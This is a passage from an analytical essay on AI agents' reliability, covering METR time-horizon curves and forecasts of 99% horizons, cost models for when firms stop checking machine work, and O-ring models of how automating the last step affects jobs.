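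But a flat curve doesn't prove that the failure rate declines, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task. Yet across all tasks, it succeeds half the time at three hours and 80% of the time at 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. On twelve-hour tasks it still succeeds 30% of the time, whereas a single half-life of three hours would give 6%. At that length it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes come from the easier ones.

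Real tasks do seem to vary like this. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a logistic curve of the kind METR fits cannot reveal that the failure rate declines within a task, however good the data, because the same curve could come from tasks in which the rate is constant or rises. Zhao proposes looking at repeated runs instead. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on an equally tricky task twice as long. If the rate declines, the longer task with the same chance of success should be more than twice as long, because the agent is less likely to fail in the later minutes.

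In METR's data, Zhao found no clear case of a declining rate for any model. For the five leading models in an older release of the data, the matching task was less than twice as long, which suggests a rising rate. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern at first, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed.

This is weak evidence for compounding errors. The test assumes that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length, which the data can't confirm, and a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Zhao is also the preprint's only author and had AI assistants do much of the derivation before checking it. Still, the result removes one reason for optimism, because the flat curve can no longer be taken as proof that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

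METR's method probably accounts for some of the flatness too. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and these failures make the fitted logistic curve shallower. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed for Claude Opus 4.6. Although that made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. When METR roughly corrected for them, the two horizons became 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, reducing the ratio between them from ten to six.

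If an agent fails mainly on hard tasks that a firm can recognise, the firm can send those tasks to people, as the airline could with group bookings, and the agent will be much more reliable on the rest than it is on average.

### How far the 99% horizon trails

These curves can also be used to forecast when agents will reach high reliability. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months, close to the 131 days that METR measured in January for the period since 2023, and that the curve keeps its shape. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon. Growing 69-fold takes 6.1 doublings, so the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 24 months after the 50% horizon does.

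METR's logistic curve implies a longer wait before the 99% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon. The horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons fixes β. If that ratio is 5, the 99% horizon is about 207 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of 7.7 doublings, or 31 months at four months per doubling. If the ratio is 10, it is about 2,060 times shorter, a gap of 11 doublings, or 44 months.

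| Success rate | Months behind the 50% horizon: constant failure rate | Logistic curve, ratio of 5 | Logistic curve, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 99% | 24 | 31 | 44 |
| 99.9% | 38 | 46 | 66 |
| 99.999% | 64 | 77 | 110 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. On these assumptions, an agent would succeed at such tasks 99% of the time in August 2027, March 2028 or April 2029, depending on the column. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it did over METR's longer record, even the constant-rate delay would be 43 months.

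A ratio near 5 seems the better guess. METR compared ways of fitting the curve by testing their predictions on held-out tasks, and giving every model the same slope worked best. With that method, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5, so its apparent ratio of 10 may be mostly noise.

In each of these models, each additional nine of reliability on tasks of a fixed length takes about the same time, which is 13 months with a constant failure rate and about 15 or 22 months with the logistic curves. This matches Karpathy's march of nines, which Rabanser and colleagues also expect. On METR-style tasks, the three to five nines they want for high-stakes autonomy would therefore arrive three to nine years after agents first succeed half the time.

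The steady pace may not hold for every length of task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data to estimate how difficulty grows with the time a task takes a person, rather than assuming the shape of that relationship. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same pattern holds at high success rates, an agent that becomes 99% reliable on two-minute tasks should soon be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones. The 99% horizon would then move quickly through that range, which includes a lot of office work, such as the eight-minute refund.

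### Why nobody has measured it

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

Verifying high reliability takes many tests. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, and for 99.9% reliability, about 3,000. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to days. Running the same task again helps only a little, because an agent that succeeds once on a task will probably succeed again. Faulty tasks also matter more when the reliability being measured is high, since a perfect agent scores only 98% if one task in fifty has a wrong answer key.

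METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. This supports the assumption of a constant delay, but only between 50% and 80%, and the occasional failures on easy tasks are a reason to doubt it at higher success rates.

One of the alternative curves METR tried caps success at 99.5%. The idea came from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If agents have a similar ceiling, longer horizons alone will never bring them to 99.9%, even on a one-minute task, and developers will have to remove the occasional errors some other way. METR didn't consider this assumption carefully, but its data can't rule out a ceiling.

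### New measurements in late 2026

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

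OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own researchers' tasks. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of work mattered as much as its length, since agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

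These figures show the flatter curve outside METR's test suite. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, so October's 46% would have fallen to 21% rather than 35%. The figures also hint that the curve is getting flatter. A logistic curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points per month are weak evidence for this, and both are for tasks much longer than 16 minutes.

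Ramez Naam, who writes about technology forecasts, similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, the delays in the forecast table are too short, because the length of tasks agents sometimes complete is growing faster than the length of tasks they usually complete.

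### Reliability beyond the success rate

Even an exact 99% horizon would leave out much of what the airline needs to know about its refund agent. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
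- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is whether it avoids breaking rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, changing bookings and paying refunds. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time and asked agents how confident they were in their work.

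Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but failed it on others, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request.

Recent agents were better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This made them more predictable, but calibration alone doesn't help the airline choose which requests to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for the requests it gets wrong. The airline needs an agent that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Newer models were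 better at this on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA. On the airline tasks, the newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

These results don't show how many nines agents have gained. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1. Because the researchers wanted reliability to be independent of accuracy, their score can rise slowly while the failure rate falls quickly. The test was also small. The researchers used only 26 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

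Their demand for three to five nines is consistent with safety engineering. The strictest level of one international standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But those limits apply only to dangerous failures. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong falls far short of three nines, but it could be acceptable if it never pays out more than $50 by mistake.

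### Trying again and taking a vote

If the airline runs an agent that is right 90% of the time five times on each request and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises to 99.1%, provided the runs fail independently. Voting at every step helps even more. With three votes per step, an agent that is 99% accurate becomes 99.97% accurate, and its success rate on a hundred-step task rises from 37% to 97%. If running cost were the only obstacle, firms could buy this extra reliability today.

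Runs of the same agent tend to fail on the same tasks. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Retrying can't help with the tasks that GPT-5 failed on every run, which were a third of the total. Majority voting lowers accuracy on tasks where the agent is usually wrong, because the majority is then wrong more often than a single run. The inconsistency that troubles Rabanser and colleagues is useful for retrying and voting, because repeated runs can correct an error only if some of them avoid it.

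Retrying also requires some way of recognising success. A programmer can rerun an agent until the code passes its tests, as long as the tests are good. The airline has no such test for a refund, and it can't undo a payment by asking the agent to try again. It could have the agent calculate each refund several times, pay only when the results match, and send the other requests to a clerk. That would catch occasional slips, but if the agent misreads a fare rule the same way every time, the results will match even though they're wrong.

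## When it pays to stop checking the machine's work

An agent's owner has to decide whether its error rate is low enough to stop checking its work, regardless of how the agent reached that rate. Premise 2 depends on that decision. In *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, the software engineer Andre Infante works through a fuller example than the refund desk.

Infante distinguishes a model's ceiling, the hardest task it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest task it sometimes fails. In people the two are fairly close, so somebody who can translate a legal treatise will hardly ever mistranslate "good morning". Language models have high ceilings and low floors, so they impress people in a demonstration and then make basic mistakes at work. Once a model's ceiling is high enough for a task, raising it further adds little, and the model's value depends on how often it fails.

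### A book of 5,000 sentences

Infante imagines a firm that translates non-fiction books. A translator costs $60 an hour and takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences, which comes to $18,000. Checking a machine's translation against the original takes the translator 100 hours, or $6,000, if there are no mistakes. If there are, the translator also has to redo the wrong sentences. The firm can instead publish the machine's version unread, but it then loses $50 in future business for every wrong sentence. Infante admits that the $50 is arbitrary. He treats the machine as almost free to run, and assumes that translators make no mistakes and catch all of the machine's.

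He doesn't say what it costs to redo one sentence. Suppose it costs $3.60, the same as translating it by hand. If the machine gets a share e of the sentences wrong, assisted work costs 6,000 + 18,000e dollars a book and unattended work costs 250,000e.

| Machine's accuracy | Cost of assisted work | Cost of unattended work | Cheapest way | Translator's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,600 | $175,000 | By hand, $18,000 | 300 |
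| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | Assisted | 250 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | Assisted | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | Assisted | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | Unattended | 0 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 | Unattended | 0 |
| 99.9% | $6,018 | $250 | Unattended | 0 |

Above 33% accuracy, the machine saves the translator more time than they spend correcting its work. This threshold is close to the figure of a little over 35% that Infante reads off his own chart. Leaving the machine unattended becomes cheapest at about 97.4% accuracy.

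### Labour drops before cost does

As on the refund desk, only the amount of labour changes abruptly at the threshold. At 97.4% accuracy, assisted and unattended work both cost about $6,500 a book, but the translator's hours fall from about 108 to zero with the switch to unattended work.

Costs then fall much faster as accuracy improves. Each percentage point of accuracy saves the firm $180 a book while the translator checks everything, because there are 50 fewer sentences to redo, but $2,500 once nobody checks. One more nine of reliability cuts the cost of a book from about $6,500 to about $650. If a nine takes 13 to 22 months, as the curves fitted to METR's data imply, the firm gets most of its savings in the year or two after it dismisses the translators.

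Just before the switch, translating a book takes a little over a third of the labour it once did, so a firm that sold 2.8 times as many books would still employ all its translators. Infante thinks this could happen where many authors want a translation but can't quite afford one. After the switch, the firm needs no translators, however many books it sells. One reader of the essay expected the firm to close too, since its customers could use the machine themselves.

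Infante thinks that driverless taxis have followed the same path. At the time of writing, he thought many industries were near the point where AI assistance first becomes worthwhile, and he guessed that the effects in many fields would show up in headline statistics within five years.

### The break-even rule

The same calculation works for any task. Let C be the cost of checking everything, R the cost of redoing everything, and L the loss if every item were an escaped error. Checked work costs C + Re and unattended work costs Le. They cost the same when the error rate is

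e* = C / (L − R)

For the book, that is 6,000 / (250,000 − 18,000), or 2.6%. For the refund desk, it is 2.00 / (200 − 3.20), or 1.0%, which corresponds to the reliability threshold of just under 99% found earlier. If a wrong sentence cost the publisher $500 instead of $50, it would pay to stop checking at about 99.8% reliability, and the translator would still be spending about 101 hours on each book just before the switch.

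Making the machine's work easier to check delays the point at which it makes sense to stop checking. If the machine marked up its version so clearly that a translator could review the book in 20 hours instead of 100, checking would remain worthwhile until accuracy reached 99.5%. But stopping would then save only about 22 hours of work, instead of 108. So a task with slow, expensive checking reaches its threshold sooner and loses more labour there. Lijo (2026) reports in *Counting the Bandages* that in OpenAI's GDPval test, an expert needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. That is 27% of the original time, compared with a third for Infante's book. Lijo points out that a firm that reviewed every output at that pace could never work more than about 3.7 times as fast as before, however good the machine became.

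If a wrong sentence costs the firm less than $5.40, the firm skips the assisted stage and goes straight from human translation to publishing the machine's version unread.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, derive a similar threshold for choosing between a chatbot, which a person operates step by step, and an agent. The cost of each is the sum of the person's time, the friction of switching between programs, and the failure rate times the cost of a failure. The agent is the better choice when its reliability is at least

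R* = chatbot's reliability + (agent's extra cost in time and friction) / (average cost of a failure)

An agent that saves time has a negative extra cost, so it can be less reliable than the chatbot and still be worth using. The same formula applies to the refund desk, with checked work in place of the chatbot. In that example, checked work is perfectly reliable and costs $2.03 a request near the threshold. The agent saves that cost, so R* is 100% minus 2.03/200, or about 99%, as before.

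Alpay and Alpay conclude that costly failures favour an earlier move to agents. This follows from their formula only when the agent takes more time or causes more friction than the chatbot, so its only advantage is that it fails less often. Firms mostly want agents to save labour, and in that case costlier failures favour a later move. If a wrong refund cost $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold would rise from 99% to 99.9%.

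In their model, use of the agent also doesn't jump suddenly, even though each task has a sharp threshold. People take time to adopt the agent, so its use grows smoothly towards a limit set by the share of tasks for which it is worth using.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a workforce changes only in discrete jumps. In its model, a firm can divide a task between people and machines in any proportion, and the total cost is the average of their costs, weighted by the share each does. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper. This result depends on two assumptions, which the paper acknowledges: costs are proportional to the amount of work, and nothing restricts the division. If a law required people to handle a fifth of the cases, their share would stop falling at a fifth. If the first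 few minutes of checking caught more errors than the last few, the cheapest arrangement could be a mixture that changed gradually.

### Checking a little

Checking a random sample of the work doesn't soften the jump, but a quick look at all of it might. If a translation's sentences are all alike, checking is worth the cost either for every sentence or for none, so a publisher gains nothing by having a translator check a random tenth of them. A quick look at every sentence, however, may catch the worst mistakes in a fraction of the time.

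Lijo models checking of this second sort as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minute is worth the most. For a draft that is wrong with probability q, the best amount of checking is

V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

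Here c is the time lost to an escaped error and R is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds. The threshold q† has the same form as the break-even rule, but review time falls smoothly to zero as the error rate approaches it. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an escaped error wastes ten hours. A reviewer should then spend 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, 6 minutes if 3% are wrong, and under a minute if 1% are wrong. Below 0.85%, the reviewer should stop checking. Each extra nine of reliability cuts review time by about 11.5 minutes, until almost none is left.

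This is the most serious objection to a jump in labour, since it rests only on the common experience that a quick look is worth something. But it doesn't apply to every task. On the refund desk, a clerk has to open the booking and reread the fare rules before any error is visible. If that takes four of the five minutes, a one-minute check is useless, and at least four minutes of work will disappear at once when the airline stops checking.

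The model also implies that while people adjust their checking in this way, a better machine makes the work faster but no more accurate. The reviewer checks less carefully as the machine improves, so errors keep escaping at a rate of 0.85%, and quality improves only after the checking has stopped.

Lijo tested part of the theory on an AI reviewer, which checked short financial briefs that another model had drafted, each containing nine figures. Lijo told the reviewer to count looking up a figure as three minutes of work and a missed error as a loss of ten hours, so checking all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none. It usually checked nothing when told that 2% of drafts were wrong, checked everything about half the time at 5%, and always checked everything at 10% or more.

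A single lookup caught about a third of the errors that Lijo had planted, so partial checking had some value, but the reviewer almost never tried it. The amount of checking therefore changed abruptly, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change. The test covered only one model, whose instructions stated its costs, and it is weak evidence about how people behave. However, a firm would produce the same pattern if it gave its staff a simple rule, such as "read every draft" or "don't read them".

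### Knowing that the threshold has passed

The break-even rule assumes the firm knows the error rate. The publisher has to estimate it, which it can do by checking a random sample of sentences. To be 95% sure the machine is wrong less than 2.6% of the time, the publisher needs about 115 sampled sentences in a row without a mistake. Checking them takes a translator a little over two hours, so the publisher could repeat the test on every book and still save nearly all the labour.

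But a machine that is only just good enough will usually fail such a test. If it gets 2% of sentences wrong, it has about a one in ten chance of translating 115 without a mistake. A cautious publisher would either check a much bigger sample or keep its translators until the machine was well past break-even. If it kept them, its costs would drop along with its labour when it finally switched, because it had put off a saving it could already have made.

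A firm that overestimates a machine's reliability stops checking too early. Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when 30% were. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. In the search model, believing a machine to be ten times better than it is wastes 33.5 minutes a draft, including the time later lost to missed errors, provided the machine's true error rate is more than ten times the threshold. Believing it to be ten times worse than it is wastes only 7 minutes, so a firm that isn't sure should keep checking.

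### Machines that flag doubtful cases

Like the airline, the publisher could remove people in stages if the machine flagged its doubtful answers. Suppose the machine marks half of its sentences as doubtful, and that half contains nine tenths of the mistakes. When overall accuracy reaches 87%, the error rate in the unmarked sentences falls below the 2.6% threshold and the publisher can stop checking them. This cuts the translator's time from 139 hours to 85. At 98.6% overall accuracy, the marked sentences pass the threshold too, which saves the remaining 54 hours. The translator's hours therefore fall in two steps instead of one, and a machine with finer grades of confidence would make the decline nearly gradual.

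*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) formalises this arrangement. A verifier scores each answer, the firm releases those above a cut-off, and after a set number of failed attempts the task goes to a person. The aim is to automate as much as possible while keeping errors among the released answers below a limit. The paper proves that lowering the cut-off or allowing more attempts can raise the share of automated work without improving its quality. This makes sense because more attempts give the machine more chances to produce a wrong answer that happens to score well. So a firm can't judge its system by the share of work it automates, or by the verifier's scores alone.

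Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how well four models flag their mistakes on six kinds of document work common in regulated finance, such as extracting terms from a fund's prospectus or reconciling an account. He calculated how much of the output a person must review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the models stated no confidence, a person had to review all of it. When they had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

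Having each model also reread and correct its own output cut the review to 44% but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. Errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups, hardly different from 17, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

On this evidence, flagging can remove about half the checking before the agent is reliable enough to work unattended. That would make the change in premise 2 much less sudden. But Ahuja worked mostly with synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real company filings, their confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For work like that, the firm again has to choose between checking everything and checking nothing.

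### Reviewers who miss things

Infante assumes that translators catch every mistake, though he acknowledges that real ones wouldn't. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors, the break-even rate becomes C / (d × (L − R)). Checking by a translator who catches 80% of mistakes is worth less, so the publisher stops checking earlier, at 96.8% accuracy instead of 97.4%. Assistance also starts to pay much later, at 81% instead of 33%, because every checked book now contains some errors the translator missed, while a book translated by hand is still assumed to have none. Imperfect review therefore shortens the assisted stage at both ends, but 108 hours of work still disappear at once when checking stops.

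A fraud department faces the same question when it considers letting software approve payments. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares human review with automation by adding up what would change. The department saves the cost of the reviews it no longer does, along with the money it would have lost to fraud that the software blocks but reviewers would have missed. Against these savings, the paper counts losses from fraud that reviewers would have caught but the software lets through, and the cost of the trouble caused to honest customers. It also includes the labour of auditing some payments after automation.

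Reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes as the machine improves, because people who search for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears. Lijo's experiment was too small to test this effect. If a translator starts to miss half the mistakes when only one sentence in 30 contains one, the publisher should stop checking once the machine reaches 94.8% accuracy, a level it has already passed.

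Firms may also let their staff's skill at finding errors decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that can improve its routine checks or train people to find errors. Under the paper's assumptions, better routine checks lower the organisation's expected costs, and it invests no more in training, and possibly less. If something later disrupts the routine checks, its people catch fewer errors than they would have without the improvement.

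### Averages that hide a disaster

An average loss of $50 per wrong sentence could come from thousands of trivial mistakes and one ruinous one. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $50, but one wrong sentence in 10,000 libels somebody and costs the publisher $500,000. The average loss then doubles to $100, and the threshold rises from 97.4% to 98.8%.

The publisher may not find this out in time. At 97.4% accuracy, a book contains about 129 wrong sentences, so the libel turns up once in 77 books on average. A firm that publishes 40 books a year could easily go two years without one. It would see only $50 mistakes in its records and would stop checking at 97.4%, even though unattended work at that accuracy really costs about $13,000 a book, twice as much as checking.

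Rare disasters may also make firms more cautious than the rule recommends. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that higher average reliability doesn't affect adoption as long as a catastrophe, such as an agent deleting a company's main database, remains plausible. They cite psychological research which found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and that one memorable failure can put them off a system far more than its likelihood warrants. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since firms use plenty of software that could ruin them, but it is a believable account of how a nervous manager thinks. If managers do think this way, no level of average reliability would be enough to make them stop checking.

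They propose limiting the damage instead. An agent could work on a copy of the data until somebody approves the changes, or in a system that can reverse whatever it does. Either measure lowers L in the break-even rule. If the airline capped automatic refunds so that no error could cost more than $50, the threshold on the refund desk would fall from 99% to 95.7%. An agent that was 97% reliable would then go from checked to unattended work as soon as the cap took effect, without having improved. Under Premise 2, labour can therefore drop suddenly even when reliability rises slowly or has stalled, because limiting the damage lowers the threshold.

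### Who pays for the errors

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu put verification at the centre of the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth shows / expert's experience

A programmer learns in milliseconds that code doesn't compile, but a start-up investor waits years to learn whether an investment was good. Experienced people can judge sooner, but they charge more, and adding computing power doesn't increase their number. The paper therefore predicts that the range of work agents can do will grow faster than the range people can afford to check, so the capacity to check will limit how much value agents create.

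That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumption that agent work adds nothing to output if nobody can affordably verify it. But at 99.9% accuracy, Infante's machine leaves five wrong sentences in a book, and readers get nearly all the benefit whether or not a translator has checked it. The argument is much stronger where nobody can measure the error rate. A publisher can sample a hundred sentences in two hours, but a firm that lets agents choose its strategy may wait years to learn how often they were wrong, so it can't know whether it has passed the threshold.

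Catalini, Hui and Wu still expect many firms to deploy agents unchecked, because others bear part of the harm. Suppose that in Infante's example each wrong sentence does $50 of damage, split evenly between the publisher and its readers. The publisher stops checking translations once the machine gets 94.4% of sentences right. At that point, errors in an unchecked book cost the publisher about $7,000, the same as checking would, and cost readers another $7,000. If the publisher bore only $5 of the $50, it would stop checking once the machine got 28% of sentences right.

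The supply of checkers may shrink as well. People learn to check work by first doing it, so firms that automate junior jobs train fewer of the experts they will need. The experts who remain help replace themselves when they record what they know, because their records become training data. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's argument, adds that AI could train new experts faster by letting them practise on simulated cases.

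A second AI system can replace a human checker only if it catches enough of the first system's mistakes. If the translation machine is 95% accurate and a separate checker catches 60% of its mistakes, 2% of sentences stay wrong and the publisher can do without a translator. If the two systems share most of their blind spots and the checker catches only 20%, 4% stay wrong, which is above the threshold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that checks with shared blind spots create false confidence.

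Liability rules determine how much of L the firm pays. If the publisher had to compensate its readers in full, its threshold would return to 97.4%. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* adds that an agent can't be sued, dismissed or struck off a professional register. Where the law requires a responsible person, as in medicine or finance, using an agent carries an extra legal risk, and the firm may keep an employee even if the cost of errors alone wouldn't justify it. Clear liability rules would reduce that risk, and firms would switch sooner.

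Catalini, Hui and Wu expect agent suppliers to sell "liability-as-a-service", guaranteeing the result and paying for mistakes as an insurer would. For the publisher with the hidden libel risk, this would replace an unpredictable $500,000 loss with a known fee. The supplier can also price the risk better than the publisher can. With a thousand customers of that size, it would see about 40,000 books and hundreds of libels a year, while a single publisher might see one libel every few years.

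But insurance works best when losses are independent, and one bad update to a model can cause losses for all the customers who rely on it at once. An insurer worried about this would charge more, cap its payouts, or require that a person keep checking the model's work.

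## Why one weak step can hold back a whole job or firm

Under premise 3, a job or firm changes only when its weakest step passes the reliability threshold, so an airline can't close its refund desk while a person still has to spot forged medical certificates. Economists modelled weak links long before AI agents existed. In some of their models firms reorganise abruptly, and in others growth rises slowly for decades. Two papers from 2026 place the decisive threshold in how well agents work together and in how firms respond to one another, rather than within a single job.

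### When the qualities of steps multiply

Most of this work builds on the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, each step of production has a quality between 0 and 1, and the output is worth the value of a flawless product multiplied by the quality of every step. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas applies the idea to the tasks within a job. For example, a programmer whose code only partially works hasn't done the job.

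If a product needs ten steps, each done at 95% quality, it is worth 60% of its full value. At 99% per step, it is worth 90%. If nine steps are at 99% and the tenth is at 50%, the product is worth only 46%. The arithmetic is the same as for one agent's errors over a long task, but here different people and machines can do the steps.

The model also explains why a firm may gain more from later improvements than from earlier ones. Raising one step from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points to the product's value when the other nine steps are at 95%, and 3.7 points when they are at 99%. But this isn't enough to cause a jump, because the product's value rises smoothly if all ten steps improve smoothly.

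### Automating the tenth step

A jump becomes possible when machines replace people in some steps but not others. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an hour, and machines take them over one at a time, at no cost and with no loss of quality.

| Steps automated | Hours of labour per product | Output per person | Staff if sales stay the same | Staff if sales rise in line with output per person |
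|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | No longer limited by labour | 0 | 0 |

Automating nine of the ten steps raises output per person at most tenfold, because each product still needs an hour of work by hand. Automating the tenth removes that limit and the need for a worker. Whether jobs disappear suddenly depends on sales. If sales stay the same, each of the ten rounds of automation removes ten of the original hundred jobs. If sales grow as fast as output per person, the firm keeps everyone through nine rounds and cuts all hundred jobs in the tenth. So an occupation that has held up well under automation, because demand for its work is growing, could have the largest sudden job losses.

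In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano called jumps of this kind discontinuities at 100% automation. He doubted that output would leap when machines took over the last step. He thought machines would probably be able to do a whole task badly before they could do it well, so people would be improving the output only modestly by the time they left.

Suppose the finished product sells for $100 if it is flawless and for proportionally less if it isn't. The worker who does the tenth step perfectly costs $30, leaving the firm $70. Once a machine can do that step at 70% quality, the firm makes the same $70 without the worker. When it switches to the machine, its output gets worse for a while and its profit doesn't jump, but the hour of labour disappears all at once, as it does when a firm stops checking.

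This reasoning only holds if poor work is worth something. An airline that gets 30% of its refunds wrong can't sell them at a discount, and it loses money on each mistake. The price of the product matters too. If a flawless product sold for $3,000, the firm would keep the $30 worker until the machine reached 99%. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for cheap products that people will buy even when they are mediocre. Where mistakes are expensive, a firm will keep a person on the last step until the machine is very reliable, while machines already do the rest of the job well.

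### More time for the steps that remain

In the ten-step example, the worker uses the time saved to make more products. They could also use it to make each product better, which is the case Gans and Goldfarb (2026) analyse in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, the qualities of tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken over.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, and that the quality of a task is 1 minus 0.1 divided by the hours spent on it. With one hour per task, each has a quality of 90%, and the product has 35% of its full value. If a machine takes over one task at 85% quality, the worker can spread the ten hours over the other nine and raise each to 91%. The product then has 36% of its full value, so the firm gains slightly even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

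Now suppose machines do nine tasks at 95% quality and the worker spends all ten hours on the last one. The product is worth 62% of its full value. If a machine could do the last task at only 30% quality, the product would be worth 19% without the worker, so the worker adds 43 percentage points. That is more than the whole product was worth before automation, so the firm could afford to pay the worker more than before. But once a machine can do the last task at 95%, the worker adds only about 2.5 points, and a firm with ordinary labour costs would probably let them go.

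This explains why Gans and Goldfarb predict both that labour income may rise under partial automation and that firms will automate in discrete steps. Automating one task changes what the firm gains from automating the others, so it may be profitable to automate several at once even though machines improve gradually. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, popular measures of exposure to AI, which add up a job's automatable tasks, overstate how many people will lose their jobs. A job with nine automatable tasks out of ten scores 90% on such a measure, but the worker may earn more once those nine are automated.

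### Chains of steps with one check at the end

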